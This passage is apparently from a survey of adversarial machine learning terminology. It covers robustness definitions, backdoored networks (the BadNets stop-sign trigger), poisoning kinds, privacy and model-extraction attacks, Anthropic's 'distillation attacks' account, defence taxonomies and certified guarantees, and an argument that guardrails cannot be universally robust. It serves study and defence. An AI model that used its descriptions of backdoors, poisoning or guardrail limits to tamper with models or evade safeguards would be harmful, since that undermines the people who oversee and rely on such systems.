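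Diochnos and colleagues measure robustness as the average number of features an attacker must change to succeed, over inputs drawn uniformly at random. For the little filter, the average is 1.25 under prediction change and 1 under each of the other definitions. The gap between definitions can be much larger. They tested a standard learning algorithm, FIND-S, on rules of the same type with 100 features. The algorithm starts by requiring all 100 and drops a feature whenever a positive example lacks it. If the true rule requires 20 features, only about one random input in a million is positive. The training set of 7,232 examples therefore almost never contains a positive example, and the learned rule still requires all 100 features. Putting those sizes into the paper's theorems gives the bounds below.

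| Definition | Proved robustness | Robustness in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | 50 | About 50 |
| Corrupted instance | Between 25 and 100.5 | About 50 |
| Error region | Between 1.25 and 21 | About 10 |

The same learned rule is thus about five times as robust under two of the definitions as under the third, and the proved ranges for corrupted instance and error region do not overlap. An attacker who wants the learned rule to output yes has to supply every feature it lacks, about 50 for a random input. Making the rule wrong takes only the roughly ten features that the true rule lacks, because the true rule then outputs yes while the learned rule still outputs no.

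The definitions differ even more for a classifier that is always right. Its error-region robustness is infinite because there is no mistake to find, but its robustness under the other definitions can still be low. Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition for this reason.

Their example is artificial, with random strings of bits as inputs and a degenerate learned rule that labels nearly every input negative. With a different learning algorithm, the three figures were nearly equal for true rules of 20 features or more. The error-region definition also requires the true label of every altered input, which an experimenter with a million altered photographs does not have. Szegedy and colleagues compared the new label with the classifier's old one, and the measure that Gilmer and colleagues found in most papers on defences compares it with the true label of the original image.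 Either is a fair substitute when the changes are tiny, but a worse one in the wider action spaces, where an attacker may change an input enough to change its true label.

### Backdoors and trojans

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) distinguishes adversarial examples, which exploit bugs in models that nobody has tampered with, from a "backdoored neural network", in which an attacker has planted a fault. A backdoored network performs well even on inputs that the buyer holds back to test it, because they do not contain the trigger that activates the fault.

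Training a large network is expensive, so people pay someone else to do it or adapt a finished model they have downloaded. Gu and colleagues assume that the supplier is the attacker, who may add training examples with labels of his choice, change the learning algorithm's settings, or set the model's weights by hand. In their main demonstration, a classifier of American road signs labelled a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed limit sign. The classifier's accuracy on clean signs fell by less than one percentage point. After they retrained the model on Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting customer might, the trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average.

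Earlier poisoning attacks were easier to notice. Gu and colleagues cite an attack by Shen and colleagues on a model that many users trained together. Poisoning 10% of the data caused the model to misclassify a chosen class 99% of the time, which anyone who tested it on clean data would have seen.

"Trojan" entered research papers at about the same time, through work by Liu and colleagues on "trojaning" neural networks. Biggio and Roli treat backdoor and trojaning attacks together, describing both as tampering with a pre-trained model and releasing it publicly in the hope that somebody will build it into a product. The two words have been near-synonyms from the start. *BadNets* already uses "backdoor" for tampering with either data or a finished model, so a reader cannot infer the method from the word.

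### Four kinds of poisoning

*When Not to Classify* describes the usual aim of poisoning as lowering a classifier's accuracy, and backdoors as a more recent aim. Once "poisoning" included backdoors, the term needed subdivisions, commonly availability, targeted, clean-label and backdoor poisoning.

Biggio and Roli write the availability attack as two nested problems. The attacker chooses poison *D*_p to

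maximise *L*(*D*_val, *w**), where *w** are the parameters that result from training on *D*_tr ∪ *D*_p.

*D*_tr is the clean training data, *D*_val is clean data that represents the model's future inputs, and *L* is the model's loss on *D*_val. To cause specific errors, the attacker relabels *D*_val with the wrong answers he wants and minimises the loss instead of maximising it. He must retrain the model for each candidate poison, so the attack takes far more computation than an evasion attack.

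A "clean-label" attack poisons the training data with correctly labelled examples, usually because the attacker does not control the labelling. The dictionary mail sent to SpamBayes was clean-label poisoning in this sense, since every message was spam.

| Kind | What the attacker controls in training | What he controls at deployment | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Some of the data | Nothing | Errors on inputs in general |
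| Targeted | Some of the data | Nothing, but he must anticipate the inputs he wants to affect | Errors on a few chosen inputs |
| Clean-label | Some inputs but not their labels | Depends on the attack | Any of the others |
| Backdoor | Some of the data; in *BadNets*, also the settings and weights | Inputs, to which he adds the trigger | Errors only when the trigger is present |

An attack can fit more than one of these four terms. "Availability" and "targeted" describe the harm, "clean-label" describes a restriction on the attacker, and "backdoor" describes how the attack works. The spam meant to block a competitor's bid was targeted and clean-label, and Nelson and colleagues also classed it as an availability attack. If a defence is reported only to stop clean-label poisoning, readers can't tell which harm it prevents.

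"Targeted" had meanwhile acquired another meaning. In the Berkeley scheme, a targeted attack harms a few particular inputs. Gilmer and colleagues, following Papernot and colleagues, call an attack targeted if it must produce a particular wrong label, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat, and Gu and colleagues use the word in much the same way. A backdoor that makes a model label any stickered sign as a speed limit is clearly targeted in this newer sense, but it is debatable whether it is targeted in the Berkeley sense, since a sticker can go on any sign. Biggio and Roli avoid the confusion by keeping the Berkeley meaning and calling the other property "error-specific".

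### Where a backdoor belongs

A backdoor attack spans both training and testing, so taxonomies that sort attacks by stage can place it differently. Biggio and Roli class backdoors as poisoning, specifically as integrity attacks on training data. They define a poisoning attacker as one who can manipulate both training and test data, which covers the sticker that triggers the backdoor at test time, while an evasion attacker can manipulate only test data. Machado and colleagues also use poisoning and evasion, but define poisoning as an attack during training and evasion as an attack during testing, so a backdoor is both. Choosing another taxonomy of the period would not have avoided the problem. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) finds that Biggio and Roli's scheme and that of Papernot and colleagues both separate training-time from test-time attacks.

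Attacks in which the attacker sets a model's weights by hand are even harder to classify. Biggio and Roli's text allows for tampering with "the trained model", but their table has rows only for training data and test data, and this attacker may not have touched the training data. A company that classified the attack as data poisoning and screened its datasets would find nothing wrong with them.

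## 2008–2026: the names of attacks that take data or models

Evasion, poisoning and backdoor attacks make a model misbehave. Other attacks leave its behaviour unchanged and use its answers to learn secrets about the people in its training data or about the model itself. The terms for these other attacks come from genetics, cryptography and statistics as well as machine learning, which is partly why they don't form a consistent system.

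### From DNA mixtures to "membership inference"

Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, wanted to help forensic scientists tell whether one person's DNA was present in a sample from many people. They used positions in the genome where people commonly differ. A person has two copies of each position, and each copy is one of two variants, A or B, so the share of A in her DNA, *Y*, is 0, 0.5 or 1. If *M* is the share of A in the mixture and *P* its share in the general population, then

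*D* = |*Y* − *P*| − |*Y* − *M*|

is positive when the person resembles the mixture more than the population. Suppose A makes up half of the copies in the population and among 99 of 100 contributors, while the hundredth contributor has two copies of A. She raises the share in the mixture from 0.5 to 0.505, so *D* is 0.005. Such a small shift proves nothing at one position, but over tens of thousands of positions the chance differences largely cancel out. In every mixture of more than 40 people, the test picked out all the contributors and nobody else, although some had supplied well under 1% of the DNA. In mixtures of two people it also flagged the contributors' relatives.

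The test needs only the frequency of each variant, and genetic studies used to publish these frequencies for whole groups of patients, partly to keep individuals from being identified. Anyone with a woman's DNA profile could therefore find out whether she had taken part in a study of people with a particular disease. *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies* reports that the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust responded by restricting access to such data.

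Dwork, Smith and colleagues, in *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, derive the "tracing" in "tracing attacks" from "traitor tracing", the cryptographic problem of finding out which customer leaked a decryption key. Vassilev and colleagues write that Homer's group introduced these attacks under that name, but the group used "trace" to mean small amounts of DNA.

The name "membership inference" spread with Shokri and colleagues' *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016), which appeared at a conference in 2017. They attacked commercial machine-learning services using the shadow-model method that Kiribuchi and colleagues describe. In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017), Yeom and colleagues came close to the same accuracy with a much simpler rule. Their attacker guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's loss on it is below a threshold,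 because training reduces the loss on the records a model learns from.

### Membership as a game

Yeom and colleagues also supplied the definition on which most later papers build. It is a game between an attacker and a "challenger", who stands for the owner of the model:

1. The challenger draws a training set *S* of *n* records from a distribution and trains a model on it.
2. He tosses a fair coin. On heads he picks a record from *S*, and on tails he draws a new one from the distribution.
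3. He gives the attacker the record and access to the model.
4. The attacker guesses how the coin fell.

The attacker's advantage is 2 Pr(correct guess) − 1, which is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

In *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!* (not the 2016 survey *SoK*), Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) found variants of this game whose details can substantially alter the results. Some variants let the attacker choose the record, which measures the risk to the most exposed person rather than to an average one. Others draw the new record in step 2 only from records outside *S*, which can let the attacker win without looking at the model. Suppose half of all records are blank. The training set almost certainly contains a blank record, so the new record is almost certainly not blank, while a member is blank about half the time. An attacker who guesses "member" for blank records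 and "not a member" for the rest is right about 75% of the time, an advantage of about 0.5. Salem and colleagues nevertheless count this among the less important differences between games.

### Six attacks on one hospital

Suppose a hospital has the records of 10,000 patients with hepatitis C. It uses them to train a classifier that predicts whether a patient's illness will be mild, moderate or severe, and it trains a language model on the doctors' notes in the same records. An attacker has access to one of the two models.

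| Attack | What else the attacker holds | What he learns |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | One person's record | Whether the hospital trained on it, and so whether she has hepatitis C |
| Attribute inference | A patient's record with one field missing, such as alcohol intake | The missing field |
| Property (or distribution) inference | Competing guesses about the patients as a group | Which guess is right, such as whether 10% or 30% were prisoners |
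| Data reconstruction | In the strictest version, the other 9,999 records | The last patient's whole record |
| Model inversion | The name of a class, such as "severe" | What a typical severe case looks like |
| Training-data extraction | Prompts for the language model | Passages from real notes |

"Reconstruction" has an older and rather different meaning in statistics. In the survey by Dwork and colleagues, the attacker already knows the harmless fields of every record and recovers one secret yes-or-no field for nearly everybody, which is closer to large-scale attribute inference. The survey gives a simple proof, due to Dinur and Nissim, that accurate statistics make this possible. Suppose the hospital has *n* patients and publishes, for every possible group of them, how many drink heavily, with each count wrong by at most α*n*. The attacker tries every possible list of heavy drinkers until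 one fits all the published counts to within α*n*. For the group of patients who really drink heavily, the true count and the count from his list are both within α*n* of the published count, so his list misses at most 2α*n* of them. By the same argument, it wrongly includes at most 2α*n* of the other patients, so it is wrong about at most 4α*n* people in total. With 1,000 patients and counts accurate to within 10, that is at most 40 people. The search would take impossibly long, but later attacks need far fewer statistics and far less computation.

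Training-data extraction is the newest of the six. Salem and colleagues treat it as reconstruction from a language model, with an untargeted version, where the attacker tries to recover any real training passage, and a targeted version, where the attacker wants a particular secret. Auditors measure the targeted version by planting "canaries" in the training data, such as a sentence giving a made-up PIN, and testing how much easier the model makes it to guess the digits. Vassilev and colleagues classify "reconstruction" under predictive AI and "data extraction" under generative AI, so in their taxonomy the two names mainly indicate which type of model leaked the data.

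### Why "model inversion" misleads

According to Vassilev and colleagues, the inversion attack that Fredrikson's group introduced recovers "class representatives", inputs that resemble the training data without being part of it. The name "inversion" suggests running the model backwards to recover the training records themselves, but a classifier gives the same answer to many inputs, so an attacker cannot tell from the answer "severe" which of them were training records. At the hospital, the attack might produce the profile of a 58-year-old heavy drinker with advanced scarring of the liver, which could match none of the 10,000 patients. The result is far more intrusive when a class consists of one person. If the model recognises the faces of staff, a typical image of the class "Nurse Green" is a picture of Nurse Green, even if it matches none of the hospital's photographs.

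Other authors use "model inversion" for guessing a missing field. Salem and colleagues credit the same work by Fredrikson's group with pioneering attribute inference, and they complain that Wu and colleagues, who first formalised attribute inference, "confusingly" called it model inversion. Wang and colleagues give a third definition, which also concerns a missing field, but the target comes from the general population instead of the training set.

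The last distinction matters when deciding whether a leak has occurred. Suppose the hospital's classifier has learned that heavy drinkers become severely ill. An attacker who knows that a man is severely ill can then guess that he drinks heavily, even if he was never a patient there. Wang and colleagues' definition counts this as model inversion. Dwork and colleagues do not regard it as a privacy attack, because finding such facts about a population is the purpose of statistics, and removing the man's record would not have protected him. Salem and colleagues leave the choice to the model's owner, who may care only about his own dataset or about the wider population too.

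### "Extraction" and "inference"

"Extraction" on its own can refer to taking a model or its training data. With language models, it can also refer to taking the hidden instructions that a developer puts before the user's text ("prompt extraction").

"Inference" is more confusing, because its two meanings turn up in the same sentences. Engineers use it for running a trained model, and privacy researchers use it for deducing secret information. An "inference-time attack" may therefore be ordinary evasion, while an "inference attack" is normally a breach of privacy. Salem and colleagues use both meanings, writing about "inference risks" and, a few pages later, about a model with an "inference API", an interface through which customers can run it.

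### Three ways to copy a model

The term "model extraction" identifies what is taken but does not indicate how good the copy is. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), Jagielski and colleagues distinguish a thief, who wants a model that performs well, from a scout, who wants to study the victim's model before attacking it. *SNIFF* (2020), a paper on extracting models by inducing hardware faults, restates these two attackers' goals formally.

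- Functional equivalence: *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every possible input *x*.
- Fidelity: *g* agrees with *f* as often as possible on inputs from a chosen distribution.
- Task accuracy: *g* gives the true answer as often as possible.

Exact extraction is stricter than all three and means recovering the same architecture and weights as the original model. For many networks, an attacker who can only send queries cannot do this, because different weights can compute the same function.

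Suppose the hospital simplifies its prediction to "severe" or "not severe" and is right about 90 of 100 test patients. One copy repeats all 100 answers, including the ten mistakes, so its fidelity is 100% and its accuracy 90%. A second copy corrects eight of those mistakes but makes three new ones, so its fidelity is 89% and its accuracy 95%. The second copy is the better product, but the first is more useful for finding patients whom the original gets wrong. Neither fidelity nor accuracy on these patients establishes functional equivalence, since the first copy might disagree with the original about the next patient.

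Jagielski and colleagues used different methods for different goals. Training a copy on the victim's answers worked against a model with millions of parameters, but randomness in training, including in the graphics processor's arithmetic, kept the copy from matching it perfectly. Calculating the weights directly produced a copy that agreed with the victim on every test sample, but they list scaling this method up as an open problem. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) replaces strict equality with a tolerance. For some networks, the copy's output was within 2⁻⁴⁵ of the original's on all but about one input in a billion.

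The meanings of these terms have already drifted. Vassilev and colleagues, citing Jagielski's group, describe a "functionally equivalent" model as one that differs from the original but "achieves similar performance at the prediction task". This definition describes task accuracy, the weakest of the three goals. The second copy of the hospital's classifier would meet it despite giving a different answer from the original for 11 patients in 100.

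### What the games prove

Salem and colleagues use one notation to define membership inference, attribute inference, property inference and data reconstruction as games. Each game specifies what the attacker knows, who chooses the target and how to score a guess. They add a fifth game, in which the attacker chooses two datasets that differ in one record and must tell which one the model was trained on. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect a model, bounds the attacker's advantage in this game. Salem and colleagues leave out model extraction because it does not directly reveal training data.

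To prove that a guarantee against one attack also limits another, researchers show how to turn the second attack into the first. Suppose an attacker can guess missing fields better for patients in the training set than for other people. Given a complete record, he can hide one field, run his attack, and answer "member" if it returns the true value. This is a membership inference attack with the same advantage, so a limit on membership inference is also a limit on attribute inference.

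The reverse method, which uses a membership test to infer a missing field, is weaker. The attacker must first guess the field's value at random, so if the field has *m* possible values, the attacker keeps only 1/*m* of the advantage. There are eight common blood groups, so proving that nobody can infer blood group with an advantage above 5% guarantees only that the advantage of membership inference is at most 40%. Even this assumes that the known fields and the blood group together identify the record.

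| A guarantee against | Also limits | Does not limit |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Attribute inference | Reconstruction, property inference |
| Attribute inference | Membership inference, more loosely | Reconstruction, property inference |
| Data reconstruction | Membership and attribute inference, often too loosely to help | Property inference |
| Property inference | None of the others | Membership inference, attribute inference, reconstruction |
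| Telling apart datasets that differ in one record | Membership inference, attribute inference and, under some conditions, reconstruction | Property inference |

The table shows that a model can resist membership inference and still permit reconstruction, which is surprising because recovering a whole record sounds harder than testing for one. This can happen because the attackers in the two games know different things. Suppose the hospital's model reveals only the sum of its patients' ages. A stranger who holds one patient's record learns almost nothing about whether she is among the 10,000, but someone who knows the other 9,999 ages can find hers by subtraction. When Salem and colleagues give the membership attacker the same knowledge, a model that resists membership inference also resists reconstruction. The table's relations therefore apply to these particular games and may not hold for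 what another author calls "membership inference".

Property inference is distinct because it targets facts about the whole group whose data trained the model. For example, a model trained on a hospital's records can reveal that 30% of the patients were prisoners, even if it reveals nothing about any individual patient.

Salem and colleagues also use their notation to show that one attack was mislabelled. Humphries and colleagues had studied a version of membership inference in which members and non-members come from different sources, such as two hospitals in different regions. An attacker can win by recognising which region the model learned from, without detecting any particular patient. Salem and colleagues prove that the attacker's advantage is at most the sum of the largest advantages in ordinary membership inference and in property inference. An attacker could therefore score highly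 in such an experiment even if the model leaked nothing about individual records.

### How the metric changes the verdict

Most early papers scored membership inference by its accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argues that this measure favours the wrong attacks, using two hypothetical attacks as an example. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random for everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. On 50,000 people, A is right about 50 for certain and about half of the other 49,950. Both attacks therefore score 25,025, although A can expose some people with certainty and B is practically useless.

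Their real example was Yeom's loss-threshold attack. They trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures, kept another 25,000 as non-members, and ran the attack on all 50,000. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct guesses overall | 30,000 of 50,000 (60%) |
| The 500 pictures most likely to be members, according to the attack | 240 members, 260 non-members |
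| The 500 pictures least likely to be members | All 500 non-members |
| Members found if the attack may wrongly flag 25 non-members | Essentially none |

The loss attack is fairly accurate largely because it recognises non-members, which seldom harms anyone. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true-positive rate (the share of members that the attack flags) at a low false-positive rate (the share of non-members that it flags), such as 0.1%. The loss attack scores 0% on this measure.

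The Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, accounts for some records being easier than others. A clear picture of a horse, for example, has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. LiRA trains shadow models with and without the record, fits a bell curve to the record's losses in each group, and checks which curve better fits the real model's loss. If a record's loss is typically 0.5 for models that trained on it and 3 for models that did not, a loss of 0.5 is strong evidence of membership. A loss of 0.10, though lower, is weak evidence if the typical figures are 0.10 and 0.12. At low false-positive rates, LiRA found about ten times as many members as earlier attacks.

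Researchers studying tracing attacks had already required a low false-positive rate. *Robust Traceability from Trace Amounts*, by Dwork, Smith and colleagues, requires that the attacker have only a negligible probability of answering "in" for someone outside the dataset. In its main theorem, an attack that meets this requirement succeeds if it identifies even one member. Machine-learning researchers later studied the problem under the name "membership inference" and measured average accuracy for several years before returning to a similar standard.

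The new measure doesn't account for how rare members are. Among 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members, an attack that flags 2% of members and 0.1% of non-members flags 500 members and 25 non-members, so about 95% of the records it flags are members. If only 500 of the 50,000 records are members, the same attack, with the same two rates, flags ten members and about 50 non-members, so only about 17% of the records it flags are members. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) shows that this share, called precision, can be poor even when an attack's advantage looks good. On one dataset, Shokri's attack had an advantage of nearly 50% and a precision of about 67%. With equal numbers of members and non-members, those figures mean that it flagged almost every member and about half of the non-members.

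LiRA has since drawn the same criticism. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that its effectiveness "has been overstated". Its precision falls well below earlier, near-perfect figures when members are rare and the model has not overfitted, and repeated runs flag different records as the most vulnerable. The paper recommends using LiRA to rank records by risk rather than to pick out a small group of victims. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026), published a month later, still calls LiRA the state of the art when the attacker can train enough shadow models, but notes that the attacker must also know details such as the model's architecture and training settings. The two judgements can both be correct, since the best available attack may still work badly under realistic conditions.

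### "Distillation attacks"

In 2026 "distillation attack", a new name for copying models, entered public debate. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a statement from the developer of the Claude models, accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic calls it a "widely used and legitimate training method" which developers routinely apply to their own models. In this usage, it becomes an attack when a competitor does it without permission, so the same set of questions and answers could be classed as an attack or not depending on which company uses it.

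A distillation attack is closest to extraction for task accuracy in Jagielski's division. According to Anthropic, the companies concentrated on particular skills, such as coding and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The switch suggests that MiniMax wanted the best available teacher rather than a faithful copy, which would have given it reason to stay with the old model.

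Distillation only partly fits the term "model extraction". Some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude grade answers so that another model could learn from the scores by trial and error. This transfers Claude's judgement without necessarily copying its way of answering. Distillation also does not have to recover any weights, so a defence that hides them could stop one kind of model extraction but do nothing against distillation. NIST's 2025 index lists model extraction only under predictive AI and has no obvious place for distillation.

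Anthropic also has an interest in making the accusations, because it competes with the three companies and uses the episode to argue for export controls on chips. It says it identified them with "high confidence" from network addresses, account data and reports from partners, but it does not publish the records. The term soon entered policy debates, and Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they impose new restrictions. Calling distillation an "attack" makes that question easier to skip, because the word presents a dispute over permission and competition as a security breach.

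### Privacy or confidentiality

NIST calls the whole class "privacy attacks", and a footnote by Vassilev and colleagues explains that a privacy violation here includes the loss of confidential information about a model. This stretches the word a long way, since privacy usually belongs to people. *A Survey of Privacy Attacks in Machine Learning* describes its subject as "privacy and confidentiality attacks", and the EU's AI Act uses "confidentiality attacks".

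"Confidentiality" is the better name for the whole class, because a secret can belong to a company as well as to a patient. It is also the usual term in computer security. However, it does not indicate who is harmed, and it describes two borderline cases poorly. A model that lets strangers guess a man's drinking habits from general medical knowledge has disclosed no confidential record, and a company that distils Claude collects answers that Anthropic sells to other customers.

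The choice of word matters in practice because the attacks need different defences. Differential privacy limits membership inference and reconstruction, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that it gives no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects the training data, not the model. They also report that several attempts to use it against property inference failed. A hospital that asks a supplier for protection from "privacy attacks" could therefore receive a differentially private classifier that a competitor can copy and that still reveals how many of the patients were prisoners.

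## 2016–2026: how defences are classified and what they are said to promise

The hospital's differentially private classifier would resist membership inference but not copying, so a buyer needs to know which attack a defence counters as well as its name. Researchers classify defences by the stage at which they act, by what they change, or by the attack they counter. A defence may be classed differently under each scheme, and in none of them does its class show whether anyone has proved that it works.

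### Six defences in three schemes

Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023) complain in *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* that surveys of defences against different attacks use entirely different taxonomies. A claim of robustness may therefore cover only some of these attacks. Adversarial training, for example, works against altered inputs but may fail against a backdoor introduced through the training data.

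Their own scheme has five stages: pre-training, training, post-training, deployment and inference. Two of these names can confuse readers. "Pre-training" means preparing the data and the model's architecture, whereas developers of language models use the word for the first and largest training run. "Deployment" covers only attacks on the stored weights of an installed model. Attacks through the model's inputs, which most authors place at deployment time, come under "inference".

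Six common defences show how the schemes differ. Adversarial training teaches a model to resist simulated evasion attacks. Input purification tries to remove an attack from an input, for instance by using an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it from its main features. Detection flags suspicious inputs, datasets or models. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. Differential privacy usually works by adding noise during training. An output filter checks a generative model's answer before the user sees it.

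The table classifies the defences by stage, by action, and by attack, which is how Vassilev and colleagues arrange mitigations. Wu and colleagues do not name the last three in their summary of defences, so the stages given for those three are extrapolations.

| Defence | Stage | What it changes | Attack it counters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Training | The model | Evasion |
| Input purification | Inference, or pre-training if it cleans training data | The input | Evasion or poisoning |
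| Detection | Pre-training, post-training or inference | Nothing; it flags the attack | Evasion or poisoning |
| Randomised smoothing | Inference, usually after training on noisy data | The input and the way the model decides | Evasion |
| Differential privacy | Training | The model | Privacy attacks, and poisoning by a few records |
| Output filter | Inference | The output | Prompt injection, jailbreaks and data leaks |

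Only adversarial training has a single place in every column. The placement of detection varies most, and even one detection method can be hard to classify. Wu and colleagues describe a method that examines how a network's internal values respond to each training example, then splits each class into two clusters. If some "speed limit" pictures are really stop signs with stickers on them, they tend to form their own cluster because the network responds to them differently. The survey lists this as a pre-training defence because its purpose is to clean the data, but the defender must first train a network on the poisoned data.

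One common scheme sorts defences by whether they change the model, change the input or detect the attack. It dates from work on image classifiers and has no obvious class for an output filter that rewrites an answer. Sorting defences by the attack they counter is convenient for someone who already knows which attack to fear, but it hides a defence's effects on other attacks. A reader who looks up poisoning may not think of differential privacy, although it limits the influence of each record and therefore what a few poisoned records can do.

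### Evidence and proof

Adversarial training looks for model weights *w* that

minimise E[ max over ‖*r*‖ ≤ *d*_max of *L*(*f*_w(*x* + *r*), *y*) ],

where *r* is the attacker's change to the input *x*, *d*_max limits its size, *y* is the true label and *L* is the loss. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with an attack algorithm. The trained model therefore resists the attacks that people have tried on it. This makes adversarial training an empirical defence, and a better attack can overturn the evidence for it, as has happened to many published defences.

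A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack of a stated kind can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented. For randomised smoothing, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard guarantee in 2019. If a share *p* of the noisy copies, more than half, receive the same label, then no change to the input smaller than

*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

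Suppose a picture has colour values between 0 and 1, the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.25, and 90% of the noisy copies are labelled "stop sign". The radius is then 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. Moving the picture a distance *d* shifts all its noisy copies by *d*/σ standard deviations. At worst, this lowers the share labelled "stop sign" from 90% to Φ(1.28 − *d*/0.25), which reaches one half only when *d* is 0.32.

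That distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. A radius of 0.32 allows an attacker to change a single value by 0.32, or every value in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels by about 0.0008, which is a fifth of the smallest step that an ordinary image file records. A sticker that covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes every value there by 0.5 moves the picture a distance of about 17, far outside the radius, so the certificate gives no protection against it.

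The certificate also does not show that the label is right. It rules out what Diochnos and colleagues call a prediction change, but a wrong label can be just as stable as a correct one. The developer also has to estimate *p* from a sample, which adds a small statistical uncertainty. If the model labels all of 1,000 noisy copies "stop sign", the developer can be 99.9% confident only that *p* is above about 99.3%, which limits the radius to 0.62.

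Differential privacy is also a certified defence, but the strength of its guarantee depends on a parameter, ε. Pure differential privacy ensures that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, which limits a membership attacker's advantage to (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). With ε = 1 the limit is 0.46, so the attacker guesses correctly at most 73% of the time. With ε = 8 it is 0.999, which rules out almost nothing. The attacker may do far worse in practice, but the evidence for that would again be empirical. The term "certified" therefore means little without the radius or the ε, and the kind of attack it covers.

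### Defence, mitigation, control, safeguard, guardrail

Researchers who propose a technique usually call it a "defence", and Machado and colleagues also use "countermeasure". Both words suggest that the attack fails, even if the technique only makes it fail more often. NIST prefers "mitigation" in its taxonomy, as does MITRE in its list for practitioners. This term is more modest and usually more accurate, because a mitigation may reduce the damage while leaving the attack possible.

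The term "control" comes from cybersecurity standards. *Proposed NIST Cybersecurity Guidelines Aim to Safeguard AI Systems* (Waters, 2025) reports NIST's plan for "control overlays", which would adapt SP 800-53, its catalogue of federal security controls, to AI. A control can be a program or a procedure, such as a monthly review of who can edit the training data. An auditor can confirm that the review takes place without measuring how many attacks it prevents.

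People who build and sell language models prefer "safeguard" and "guardrail", often for the same product. *OneShield* (2025), a paper on such tools, lists LlamaGuard among "guardrail solutions" and calls it a "safeguard model". *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes external guardrails as separate models that check the main model's inputs and outputs.

In a preprint on the limits of guardrails, NIST researcher Apostol Vassilev (2025) uses "guardrail" much more broadly, to cover policies, technical controls and monitoring. The examples range from cleaning training data and tuning the model to restricting access by job role and keeping audit logs. Every defence in the table above could count as a guardrail under this definition, but only the output filter and some kinds of detection and purification would under the narrower one. A report that "the guardrails failed" could therefore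 mean that one filter missed a message or that a company's whole security programme did not work.

### Robust against what

Machado and colleagues define robustness as a model or defence's ability to tolerate adversarial disturbances. They class noise separately because it isn't designed to cause errors. The digit classifier that Szegedy and colleagues tested, for example, coped far better with heavy random noise than with small changes chosen by an attack. An attacker needs to find only one error near an input, whereas a test with random noise estimates how often such errors occur.

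Robustness to distribution shift differs from robustness to attack. A hospital's classifier may lose accuracy when the hospital starts to treat older patients, even though nobody has tampered with its inputs. Training on data from older patients could reduce this loss without making the classifier any harder to attack.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, uses "robustness" broadly, to mean maintaining performance under a variety of circumstances, and treats it as part of reliability. Security and resilience come under a separate heading, where resilience is the ability to withstand unexpected adverse events, or to fail gracefully and return to normal. Security means protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability, and includes resilience along with measures to prevent and respond to attacks. For a self-driving car, reading signs correctly in fog is robustness,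 keeping attackers from altering the sign classifier is security, and slowing down safely when the classifier stops working is resilience.

Vassilev and colleagues say they adopt all three concepts from the framework. But their summary describes robustness as the ability to withstand "security and privacy challenges", citing the framework. This is narrower than the framework's meaning and matches how researchers in adversarial machine learning already used the word. A supplier who had tested a model in bad weather could truthfully call it robust in the framework's sense, but a customer who had read only the taxonomy would take this to mean that the model can withstand attacks.

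### Vassilev's argument about guardrails

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026, *IEEE Security & Privacy*) uses "robust" in a stricter sense than any of these. NIST's announcement quotes its conclusion that there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". A universally robust set would let no adversarial prompt through, however long an attacker searched. Robust accuracy, by contrast, is the share of inputs a model classifies correctly under attack, and a smoothing certificate covers only small changes to one input. A model can do well on either measure even if universal robustness is impossible.

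The preprint gives the full argument. Its first premise is that every guardrail is a computation. Vassilev models this computation as a checker that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and the checker can verify a proof of it. The second premise is that prompts can be any length, so there are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because adding harmless text before one makes another.

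Vassilev next adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. It concerns the statement "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, so the statement is true of infinitely many unacceptable prompts. Suppose the checker could verify it for one of them. A program could then search through prompts and proofs until it found such a prompt, and output it. Writing *n* into this program takes only about log₂ *n* bits, so for large *n* the whole program is shorter than *n* bits. But the verified statement says that no program that short can output the prompt, which is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement when *n* is large.

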